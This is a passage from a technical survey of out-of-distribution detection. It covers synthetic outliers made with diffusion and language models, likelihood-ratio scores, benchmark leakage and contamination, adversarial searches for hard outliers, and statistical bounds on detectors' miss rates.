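| CIFAR-10 | 61.6% | 63.7% |
| Textures | 80.3% | 71.1% |
| Places365 | 78.3% | 67.9% |
| Average | 75.5% | 77.1% |

The higher average comes entirely from SVHN. Without it, EAT averages 73.9% and VMF-GOS 72.8%. So whether virtual outliers can replace real ones depends on which outliers the system will encounter. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the virtual outliers, since VMF-GOS has its own losses for the imbalanced classes and uses ODIN's input perturbation at test time.

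### When a real outlier has the features of ID data

Virtual outliers can't help if the network gives a real outlier the same features as an ID input, as can happen when a cat-and-dog classifier receives an airplane. Suppose the classifier uses a single feature, with cats near 0, dogs near 1 and the airplane at 0.9. Virtual outliers at 3 or −2 don't help it tell the airplane from a dog at 0.9, and one at 0.9 would lead it to flag both.

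Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a *reliable* outlier. An outlier is reliable with respect to a mapping, such as the one from images to features, if its mapped value lies outside the region that ID data can reach. An airplane is a reliable outlier in image space but not in this classifier's feature space.

To detect the airplane, the network has to extract different information from the image. A virtual outlier has no corresponding image, so it can't directly train the earlier layers to extract that information. Generated and altered images pass through every layer, which may be one reason CSI and ATOL did better than VOS and NPOS on CIFAR-10.

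Complete images help only if they differ from the ID data in a relevant way. Training on images of rotated dogs may teach a network to represent orientation, but not necessarily wings. The eye disease experiment may show a similar limit for virtual outliers, since representing the signs of glaucoma would do little to help a network grade diabetic damage. GCOS raised the AUROC there by almost ten points but left it below 80%, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining errors come from missing features rather than badly placed outliers.

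## Using pretrained generative models as a source of outliers

A generator trained only on cats and dogs is unlikely to draw a convincing airplane. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, can draw one because it learned from 5 billion captioned images gathered from the web. A large language model can also write outliers for a text classifier. These outliers are realistic and can include things, such as wings, that the task's training set lacks.

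The information about airplanes comes from the generator's training set, which covers much of what people photograph and post online. Methods that use such a generator therefore depend indirectly on OOD data, and "without OOD data" means only that nobody collected outliers for this particular task. That may be enough for someone building a detector who mainly wants to avoid collecting outliers. The indirect dependence matters more when interpreting benchmark results, because most of the test outliers are also web photographs.

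### From an embedding to a finished outlier

Outliers close to the training data are hard to request in words, since many of them have no name. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, get around this by changing the vector that represents a word inside the generator, called its embedding. Their method, Dream-OOD, has five steps:

1. Take the embedding $\mathcal{T}(y)$ of each class name $y$ from Stable Diffusion's text encoder.
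2. Train an image network so that the feature vector $z$ of each training image, scaled to length 1, points towards the embedding of its class. The loss is $-\log\bigl(e^{\mathcal{T}(y)^\top z/t} / \sum_j e^{\mathcal{T}(y_j)^\top z/t}\bigr)$, with a temperature $t$ of 0.1. Images and words now share one space.
3. Make an outlier vector in this space as NPOS does, by adding noise to the features of an isolated training image.
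4. Put this vector in place of the class name in a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a [class]". Stable Diffusion starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the altered prompt, until it has an image.
5. Train a classifier on the real training images and the generated outliers, using the energy penalty from VOS.

With a little noise, the word "jellyfish" still produces an image resembling a jellyfish, and more noise moves the image further from the class. Too much noise produces far-OOD images that no longer help the classifier learn a tight boundary. Du and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 for each of their two tasks.

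With ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes) as the ID data, Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 38.8%, compared with 48.7% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. With CIFAR-100, the FPR95 fell from 80.2% to 40.3%, but the 80.2% baseline was unusually weak. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 48.3% for a classifier trained without outliers and tested on the same kinds of images. Against that baseline, the gain would be only eight points.

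The altered embeddings worked better than real words. When Du and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100, the AUROC was 87.8%, lower than the 89.5% the energy score reached without any outliers. Dream-OOD, which uses the altered embeddings, reached 92.0%. Outliers near the edge of the training data are evidently more useful than images of many other kinds of things.

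### Steering the generator with the classifier

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the training features that are easiest to push into another class. It moves each feature in small steps that increase the classification loss until the predicted class changes, takes two more steps, and turns the result into an image as Dream-OOD does. FPR95 fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-100 but only to 35.4% on ImageNet-100.

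A feature that crosses from "horse" to "deer" could simply become a deer rather than an outlier. Liao and colleagues found that images gradually turn into another class if the steps continue for too long. When they skipped the push and used images generated from ordinary training features as outliers, the FPR95 was 99.6% and the AUROC 7.8%, because the network had learned to reject its own classes. This is an extreme form of the mistaken OOD generation that ATOL tries to avoid.

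Gao and colleagues object that altering a class name mostly changes what a picture shows, and seldom its style or setting. Their method, GOOD, starts from an ordinary prompt for a training class and intervenes while the image forms. At each denoising step, the diffusion model has an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the finished image. GOOD passes this estimate to the classifier and moves it in the direction that raises its energy:

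$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + \mu\,\nabla_{\hat{x}} E(\hat{x})$$

A second correction, of size $\rho$, acts on the noisy image itself. Another version of the method replaces the energy with the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image in feature space. Hens produced this way keep their general shape but have distorted combs, feathers and claws. Gao and colleagues use about 23,000 outliers in total, drawn from 25 combinations of $\mu$ and $\rho$ so that they range from subtle to obvious. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also steers with the energy score, but edits training images with an in-painting model and a multimodal language model.

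The table gives FPR95 figures, averaged over all the OOD datasets except in the Textures column:

| Method | Outliers in training | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100, Textures only | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | None | 48.7% | 63.8% | 80.2% |
| KNN | None | 41.4% | 12.9% | 74.3% |
| VOS | Virtual | 49.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| NPOS | Virtual | 44.0% | 9.0% | 46.7% |
| Dream-OOD | Generated images | 38.8% | 54.0% | 40.3% |
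| BOOD | Generated images | 35.4% | 51.9% | 10.7% |
| GOOD | Generated images | 17.7% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

GOOD's lead on ImageNet-100 comes only partly from its outliers. With the energy score, the one closest to what the other image methods use, its FPR95 was 30.8%. The remaining 13 points come from a new score that combines energy with nearest-neighbour distance. The weight on the distance is

$$w = 1 - e^{-a\,\text{KL}(q_{\text{test}} \,\|\, q_{\text{ID}})}$$

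where $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{ID}}$ are the distributions of these distances in the test set and in held-out ID data, and $a$ is a positive constant. The detector therefore adapts to each test set before scoring it. In a deployment where one input in a thousand is OOD, the two distributions would be nearly the same, $w$ would be close to zero, and the score would fall back to the energy. The fairer figure for GOOD is 30.8%, which is still the best result for generated images on ImageNet-100.

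Guidance from the classifier also limits which outliers the method finds, because it leads towards images that the classifier already gives unusual energy or features. The gradient does not lead towards more dangerous outliers, such as an image of an airplane that gets the same features as a dog.

### Asking a language model for outliers

For text, the prompt can describe the outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model to write them. For near-OOD text, they gave the model a few ID examples and asked for something related but different. In one case, they showed it comments from news sites with their labels and asked for film reviews of matching sentiment. They generated far-OOD text in two stages. They first asked for ten mathematics questions, then showed the model five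 such questions and asked for five new ones with worked answers, which made the output more varied. They then filtered out invalid, repetitive, very long and very short texts.

The detector is a smaller language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned to give one of three labels: positive, negative or OOD. Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each pair of ID and OOD datasets. They compared it with a detector trained on real examples from the OOD dataset and with four scores (MSP, energy, ReAct and DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the last layer) from a classifier trained without outliers. These are the FPR95 figures:

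| ID data | OOD data | Best of four scores, no outliers | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments (toxicity) | School mathematics | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| News comments | Python problems | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| News comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| News comments | Statements about minorities | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical requests (harm) | School mathematics | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
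| Unethical requests | Python problems | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unethical requests | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical requests | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Synthetic outliers work as well as real ones on far-OOD text and less well on near-OOD text, though still far better than the scores. The "real" statements about minorities come from ToxiGen, which is itself machine-generated, so in that row "real" only means taken from the same dataset as the test. Synthetic outliers also did well in a test on a reward model, which rates a language model's answers during training. This one is reliable on chat but poor at judging mathematics and code. A single extra layer trained on synthetic data classified the type of input text with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% when trained on real data.

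The extra label can make the classifier worse at its original task. In the experiment with sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on the ID data fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. A separate yes-or-no detector avoids this because it leaves the original classifier unchanged. In the experiments on news comments, the separate detector detected outliers about as well as a classifier with the extra label.

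The main weakness of these results is that the prompts describe the test data. The prompt for school mathematics specifies questions with "a subject, problem and numbers" and requires the final answer to follow four hash signs, exactly as in the real test set. A builder who can write this prompt already knows that the system will receive mathematics questions. The method is useful because builders don't have to collect outliers, but they still have to foresee what kind will occur.

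Abbas and colleagues also tested detectors on subjects absent from the prompts. A detector trained only on Llama 3's statements about minorities had an FPR95 41 points higher on mathematics questions than one trained on ToxiGen's statements. Adding synthetic mathematics closed that gap. It also closed a gap of about six points on the Python problems, even though there was still no prompt for Python. So broader prompts help with subjects absent from them, at least when those subjects resemble one that is included.

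The near-OOD results also leave it unclear which differences should count as OOD. When the detector for news comments had to choose one of its three labels, it gave 145 statements about minorities a toxicity label instead of marking them as OOD, and 111 of those labels were right. An operator might prefer a correct label to a rejection. FPR95, which uses its own threshold, counts every OOD statement the detector accepts as a failure, even if the toxicity label is right.

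### The base model as the unknown distribution

A language model can also help without writing any outliers. Many builders take a general *base model* and fine-tune it on text from their own field. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. Written so that a higher score means more like the ID data, the formula is

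$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Each log probability is the sum of each word's log probability given the words before it. The score estimates the ideal ratio of ID density to OOD density, using the base model in place of the unknown OOD distribution. This assumes that outliers are ordinary human language.

Suppose a base model is fine-tuned on legal contracts, and a text's score is its log probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log probability under the base model. A long clause gets −40 from the fine-tuned model and −60 from the base model, so its score is 20. A short joke gets −11 and −10, so its score is −1. Either model alone would rank the joke above the clause because short texts have fewer words to predict. The subtraction removes most of this effect.

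The same thing happens with real data. With long newsgroup posts as the ID data and short film reviews as the OOD data, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.8%, and the ratio had 100%. It was also better on three sets of requests to digital assistants, where the OOD requests come from the same general field:

| Dataset | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Method that uses class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
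| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

These are AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The last column is for a version of the Mahalanobis score, and its advantage on CLINC150 probably comes from that dataset's 150 labelled classes. Earlier researchers who used GPT-2, a much smaller model, found that the ratio did worse than another method, so the quality of the base model seems to matter.

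The assumption fails for spam text messages, where the ratio had an AUROC of 86.6% and plain likelihood had 96.0%. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The base model also assigns such text a low probability, so it no longer represents the outliers well. Replacing the base model with one fine-tuned on real spam raised the AUROC to 100%, but the detector then depends on collected outliers again. On the Enron emails, the ratio reached 99.1% without any spam for training, against 72.1% for likelihood.

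The ratio also has difficulty with short questions. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, it had an AUROC of only 21% at separating competition mathematics from general reading questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question first. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, for example, it calculated a percentage of states and answered 30. Scoring the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 74%. The same method reached only 39% for a model fine-tuned on law, while scoring the answer alone reached 91%. Scoring the answer alone was better than chance in all these tests, but a builder needs OOD questions to find out which version works best.

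### What a generator leaves out

Gao and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion struggles to produce images with features like those in the Textures dataset, and that every method of generating full images does badly on that dataset. In the table of image methods, KNN, which uses no outliers, accepts 12.9% of the textures, while Dream-OOD accepts 54.0%. Dream-OOD does better on the other three OOD datasets, which show scenes, plants and animals, where it accepts 33.6% of images on average and KNN accepts 50.9%.

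Liao and colleagues likewise expect their method to perform worse when the task's data differ greatly from the generator's training data. This is likely to be a serious limit for radar, radio signals or scans from an unusual medical scanner, because a generator learns little about such data from web photographs. The generator's resolution can also matter. On the small CIFAR-100 images, GOOD had an FPR95 of 25.7% with a generator built for 512 × 512 images and 19.5% with one built for 128 × 128.

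A generator may refuse to produce some outliers even if it is capable of producing them. A detector of harmful text needs harmful examples, but developers train many language models to decline harmful requests. Llama 3 wrote the examples that Abbas and colleagues asked for, but another model might refuse or write only mild ones. The detector would then lack examples of the worst inputs, which its operator probably most wants to catch.

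Knowledge from the web can also make a test easier than it looks. Film reviews, school mathematics problems and photographs of scenery were all online long before these generators were trained, so the training sets probably contain test items or close copies of them. Even a generator that can't reproduce these items exactly benefits from having learned what such things generally look like. It has no such advantage with a new kind of scam or a fault in a new sensor, so good benchmark results are weak evidence of how well it would simulate either.

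Generating outliers and training on them takes a moderate amount of computation. Liao and colleagues report about 7.5 hours to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 hours to train the detector, and everything else took under an hour. At the same rate, generating 1,000 images for each of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes would take about 75 hours. GOOD needs fewer images but more computation per image, because it calculates gradients at every denoising step. For text, a smaller generator is often enough. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the 8-billion-parameter version left the result on school mathematics unchanged but raised the FPR95 on film reviews from 10.2% to 13.6%.

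### Compared with collecting real outliers

The main results for Dream-OOD, BOOD and GOOD show that generated images beat most virtual outliers and most scores that use no outliers. Matching the auxiliary outliers used in Outlier Exposure would be harder, and the results can't show whether generated images do so because they don't include a classifier trained on collected photographs.

The real outliers in the text experiments come from the same dataset as the test data, and hardly any developers have outliers like that. Abbas and colleagues didn't test a more realistic baseline, such as a broad collection like WikiText-2 or C4, which others have used as auxiliary outliers for text.

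With generated outliers, unlike collected ones, the network can also lower its loss by recognising traces of the generator. In Dream-OOD, for example, every ID image is a real photograph and every outlier comes from Stable Diffusion. The network's success on real outliers shows that it learns more than these traces, but some of the training may still be wasted on them. ATOL reduces the problem by generating ID images as well. Du and colleagues also generate ID images, but to improve classification accuracy rather than to balance the outliers.

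The strongest reason to generate outliers is control over what they contain. A generator can produce a thousand near misses for each class, which is useful because most detectors do worst on near-OOD inputs, while a collection is limited to what people happened to photograph. Generating outliers also avoids storing other people's pictures, though the generator's developers had to gather them to train it. The outputs still need to be checked for ID classes, since an image intended as an outlier may show a hen when "hen" is one of the training classes. For everyday photographs and ordinary prose, a builder could reasonably use both a broad collection for variety and generated examples close to the training classes. For an unusual sensor, there may be no collection or suitable generator, in which case holding out part of the training data is more practical.

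## How experiments imitate the absence of OOD data, and what such tests can show

Researchers usually imitate the absence of OOD data by treating one dataset as ID and withholding others until the detector is built and tuned. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, for example, the classifier trains on 50,000 images. Another 1,000 ID images are available for tuning, and the final test compares 9,000 other ID images with images from six withheld datasets. One of the six, CIFAR-100, is the ID dataset in another benchmark, so it is unknown here only to the extent that the experimenter keeps it from the detector.

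Some researchers instead split the classes of a single dataset, as in the PEELER experiment on CIFAR-10, so that the detector can't succeed by relying on differences in image style. Zhang and colleagues consider this a good test of near-OOD detection but too small to represent real problems. Every near-OOD group in OpenOOD includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data, which has a similar effect.

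### How knowledge of the test data gets in

Information about the test outliers leaks most obviously when researchers tune a detector's parameters on samples of them, as the ODIN paper did. OD-test prevents this by holding back some outlier datasets for the final test. Other leaks can remain even if nobody tunes on the test data.

How well a score works depends on the network it is used with. On ImageNet-1K, ASH and ReAct were the two best scores for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but Zhang and colleagues found that both did much worse on vision transformers, a newer type of network, even though the transformers were better classifiers (about 81% accuracy compared with 76%). Researchers designed most of these scores for convolutional networks, so a builder using a different type may not get the published results.

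Pretrained weights are harder to check, because the pretraining images may resemble the withheld ones. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examines whether such overlap affects detection in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes some of the paper's OOD classes. Pretraining generally improved detection, but the improvement was not substantially different for the OOD classes in ImageNet-21K. It therefore seems to come from better features in general, not just from familiarity with particular outliers.

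The last leak comes from using the same test sets for years. Even if each researcher follows the rules, the field as a whole is tuning on the house-number and texture datasets if researchers all keep the ideas that improve results on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one reason near-OOD detection has improved more slowly than far-OOD detection, since earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

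### What OpenOOD shares between tuning and testing

OpenOOD v1.5 keeps its training, tuning and test outliers separate, but the tuning images come from two collections that also supply test images:

| ID data | OOD images for tuning | Test set from the same collection | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet (near-OOD) | The other CIFAR dataset (near-OOD); MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 (far-OOD) |
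| ImageNet-200 or ImageNet-1K | 1,763 from OpenImage-O | OpenImage-O (far-OOD) | SSB-hard, NINCO (near-OOD); iNaturalist, Textures (far-OOD) |

In the CIFAR benchmarks, the categories used for tuning do not appear in the test, but the tuning and test photographs come from the same collection and were processed in the same way.

The separation is less clear for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues state as a general rule that tuning and test categories do not overlap, but they don't explain how they applied it to OpenImage-O. The 1,763 images used for tuning are a tenth of the dataset's 17,632, which looks more like a random sample than a selection of categories. If it is random, similar objects could appear in both the tuning and test sets.

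Half of the near-OOD average for CIFAR and a third of the far-OOD average for ImageNet come from a collection also sampled for tuning. The effect is probably small for a detector with one parameter, but Mondal and colleagues found that the choice of tuning set can change how detectors rank. Readers can check whether a detector's advantage also appears on the test sets from other collections.

The ID half of the test is also easier than deployment, because its images come from the same source as the training set. OpenOOD has a "full-spectrum" version that adds corrupted images, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of the training classes, and counts them all as ID. With ImageNet-1K, this lowers the MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8%, although the OOD images are the same. Zhang and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a fault in the detectors. But the classifier's accuracy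 also falls, from 76% on ordinary images to 54% on the mixture, so many of the flagged images may be ones it misclassifies.

### Test images that are not really OOD

Even properly withheld images can give misleading results. Early papers often tested on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN photographs shrunk to CIFAR size. Zhang and colleagues exclude these versions because the resizing left obvious artefacts that make detection trivial, so the high AUROCs that ODIN and its successors reached on them should be given somewhat less weight.

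Other test sets are too hard because they contain the objects the classifier was trained to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, ignoring unclear cases, and counted those that showed an object from one of its thousand classes:

| Test set | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
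| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

In some cases the categories overlap. For example, Places has a hayfield category, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In others, an image happens to contain an ImageNet object, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures or a plate beside a table knife.

If a share $c$ of the test images contain ID objects, the measured FPR95 is

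$$(1-c)\,m + c\,a$$

where $m$ is the true miss rate and $a$ is the share of the contaminated images that the detector accepts. With SSB-hard's 41.6%, a detector that misses 30% of real outliers and accepts 95% of the contaminated images gets a measured FPR95 of 57%. A perfect detector would get 40%.

The AUROC has a similar ceiling. If a perfect detector scores the contaminated images like ordinary ID images, it ranks them as more OOD than an ID image only half the time, so its AUROC on SSB-hard is 58.4% + 20.8% = 79.2%. The best AUROC that Mondal and colleagues report on this set for a ResNet-50 is 73.8%. Some of the apparent weakness of detectors on near-OOD data may therefore be a fault of the test.

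Contamination can also penalise the better of two models. In one photograph, a flying fox hangs in front of oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a miss, while a ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with the MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

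To replace these test sets, they made NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose each class by hand, inspected every image themselves, and removed any that showed or might have shown an ID object. They read the class names literally, so a Sumatran orangutan can't count as OOD because one of ImageNet's names for the Bornean species is "orangutan". *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes another hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

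Results on NINCO vary greatly between classes. The detector with the best average was a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score. It still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they confuse with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class, because an average can hide failures that matter to a particular user.

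They also made 17 "unit tests" from simple artificial images, such as plain black ones, which a camera fault could produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP accepted none. Evidently, a detector that does well on difficult photographs can still fail on simple artificial images.

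NINCO removes the labelling errors but doesn't make the test representative. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw a random sample from everything a classifier might encounter. They also chose to count an image as ID if any ID object is visible, but a user who cares about the main subject would want the image of the flying fox flagged even if oranges are also visible.

### Searching for hard outliers

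Instead of choosing datasets, researchers can have a program look for outliers that detectors find difficult. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains a GAN to make images that look similar to the training data but belong to no training class. Its generator $G$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(1-D(x))\bigr] + \lambda_p\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(x, x_{\text{ID}})\bigr] - \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(x)\bigr]$$

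where $x$ is a generated image. The first term rewards realism, and $d$ measures the visual difference from a training image. The last term rewards disagreement among several classifiers trained on the ID data. $I(x)$ is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one classifier is certain of "cat" and another of "dog", $I$ is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If both are undecided between the two, $I$ is zero. A final filter removes images with too little disagreement, which may still show a training class, and those with too much, which may be far-OOD.

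The generated images contain recognisable patches of the original classes in a strange arrangement. They were harder for detectors than the usual test sets. With ImageNet as the ID data, the best of four vision transformers had an AUROC of 84.7% on them, compared with 91.4% on ImageNet-O. The four models ranked in the same order on both, and the order was broadly the same in the paper's other comparisons. The paper concludes that a separate OOD dataset might not be necessary for evaluation.

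As the paper says, this conclusion assumes that the usual benchmarks indicate real-world performance. The benchmark here is ImageNet-O, where about a fifth of the images contain ID objects. Zhang and colleagues also consider it biased, because its makers selected images that fooled one ResNet-50 with the MSP. Even if the ranking is right, the generated images don't establish a miss rate, because it is unknown whether real outliers are as hard to detect as these or as easy as the usual ones. The generated images may be useful for comparing models when no OOD data are available, but not for deciding whether the best model is good enough.

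Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, search for the failures of one detector at a time. They start with known outliers and define ways to vary them using a few numbers $z$. These can describe a rotation, shift, scaling and shear, or a change of colour, or they can be the input to a generator trained on the outliers. The search samples from

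$$p(z) \propto e^{S(g(z))/T}$$

where $g(z)$ is the resulting image, $S$ is the detector's score and $T$ is a temperature. Each step proposes a small random change to $z$. The search always accepts a change that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. With $T = 1$, it accepts a drop of 0.5 about 61% of the time, which lets it escape from places where every small change makes the score worse. After 2,000 steps it keeps the highest-scoring image.

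The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and images of house numbers as the outliers. For comparison, it includes results for a search over tiny changes to individual pixels. ATOM and GOOD are detectors trained to resist such changes.

| Detector | Ordinary test images | Pixel changes | Rotation, shift, scale, shear | Colour | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, tuned on house numbers | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
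| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| GOOD | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

Four of these detectors score almost the same on the ordinary test but differ widely under the searches. Every detector in the study had clear weaknesses, and resistance to one search didn't carry over to another. ATOM hardly changes under the pixel search but drops to 61.6% on generated house numbers. CSI does well on the house numbers but badly under the pixel search, and its AUROC on generated faces is only 48.4%. CSI's resistance to rotation and colour changes probably comes from training on similar changes.

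The low figures are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how often a detector fails. Even if a detector misses only one variation in 1,000, trying 2,000 independent random variations has an 86% chance of finding a miss, and a directed search should do better. Hard outliers found by attacking one detector also may not be hard for another. Yoon and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure and CSI could detect each other's worst cases.

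### What a clean result proves

To estimate how often a detector fails, a tester has to draw outliers at random instead of searching for the worst. Suppose a simulator produces 300 independent outliers and the detector, with its threshold already fixed, catches all of them. If the true miss rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%$$

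If a detector catches all 300 outliers in a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce no misses less than 5% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of outliers, so with no misses it is 9.5% for 30 outliers and 0.1% for 3,000. With three misses in 300, the bound is about 2.6%.

The outliers have to be independent. If the 300 images are ten versions of each of 30 scenes, and the detector always treats the versions of a scene alike, the tester has only 30 independent results and a bound of 9.5%. Similarly, NINCO's 5,879 images can give a precise miss rate for its own 64 classes, but a claim about new classes rests on a non-random sample of 64 classes.

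Trying several detectors on the same test also weakens the result. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 outliers. If a builder tries 20 such detectors and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one catches every outlier is 63%. Reporting only that detector, with a bound of 1% on its miss rate, would overstate the confidence that the test supports. The builder can avoid this by choosing a detector first and then testing it on 300 new outliers, which is easy with a simulator but may be impossible with a fixed collection of real images.

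The bound still applies only to the distribution the simulator samples from, however many simulated outliers are tested. Suppose 90% of the OOD inputs in deployment follow that distribution and the other 10% do not. The test gives no information about the 10%, so the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.9 × 0.99% + 10% = 10.9%. The tester also can't learn the 90% figure from the simulator, because it depends on which inputs the system will receive.

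## Limits in safety settings

An operator can't determine how many harmful errors get through from the detector's miss rate alone, because a model can handle an OOD input correctly and get an ID input wrong. This would be true even if testers could measure the miss rate on exactly the outliers that the system will encounter.

### OOD inputs and errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should reject an input exactly when the model's answer is wrong, whatever distribution the input comes from. The paper shows how this differs from OOD detection by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs. Its network classifies 93.7% of the originals correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. If photographs at factor 2 count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector discards about four correct answers for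 every error it stops at that brightness, and it still accepts every error on the originals.

Guérin and colleagues tested two networks on three ID datasets, each paired with nine OOD sets, for a total of 54 settings. Three of the OOD sets contained new classes, three altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and three adversarial images. In each setting, they used the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and measured the share of the network's errors it would catch. When the OOD images showed new classes, the median share was below 93%, so the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these settings. It did even worse on altered and adversarial images.

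The share of errors that OOD detection can catch depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a network has 93.7% accuracy on ID data and gets every OOD input wrong. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, it makes 63 ID errors and 1,000 OOD errors, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of them. If only 10 inputs in 1,000 are OOD, the network makes about 62 ID errors and 10 OOD errors, and the same detector catches 14%. OOD detection can still be worthwhile, because an operator can estimate the ID error rate from ordinary test data and plan for it, but can't do this for errors on unforeseen inputs, which may also be more serious.

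Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which accepts only features inside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD inputs. Fitting the boxes without misclassified training images raised its average recall of errors from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. For the other five monitors, the experiment used the threshold that gave the best result on each test, which a deployed system could not do.

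Later work in other fields has similar findings. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites recent studies showing that methods optimised for OOD detection generally do less well at detecting a model's failures. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict material properties, errors were larger on OOD data than on ID data in only 153 of 264 settings. In the other 111, flagging every OOD material would not have picked out less accurate predictions.

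An OOD score can also fail because it is computed from the predicted outcome, not the real one. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) analyses controllers that predict the next state for each possible action and check whether the predicted state looks familiar. Suppose changing the action by one unit moves the true state by at least 2 units but moves the model's prediction by only 0.1. The predicted state stays near familiar ones, so the detector may accept the action. If the prediction for the original action was exact, the prediction for the new action is wrong by at least 1.9 units.

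### The objection to classifiers as detectors

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that no new score can fix a detector built on a classifier, because a classifier needn't learn what distinguishes its classes from everything else. A small network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced much the same features for dogs as for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting dogs.

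To test how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. Ordinary detectors don't have the OOD images to train on, yet even with them the classifier couldn't fully separate ImageNet photographs from the hardest OOD set. With features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet images, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better with the same features.

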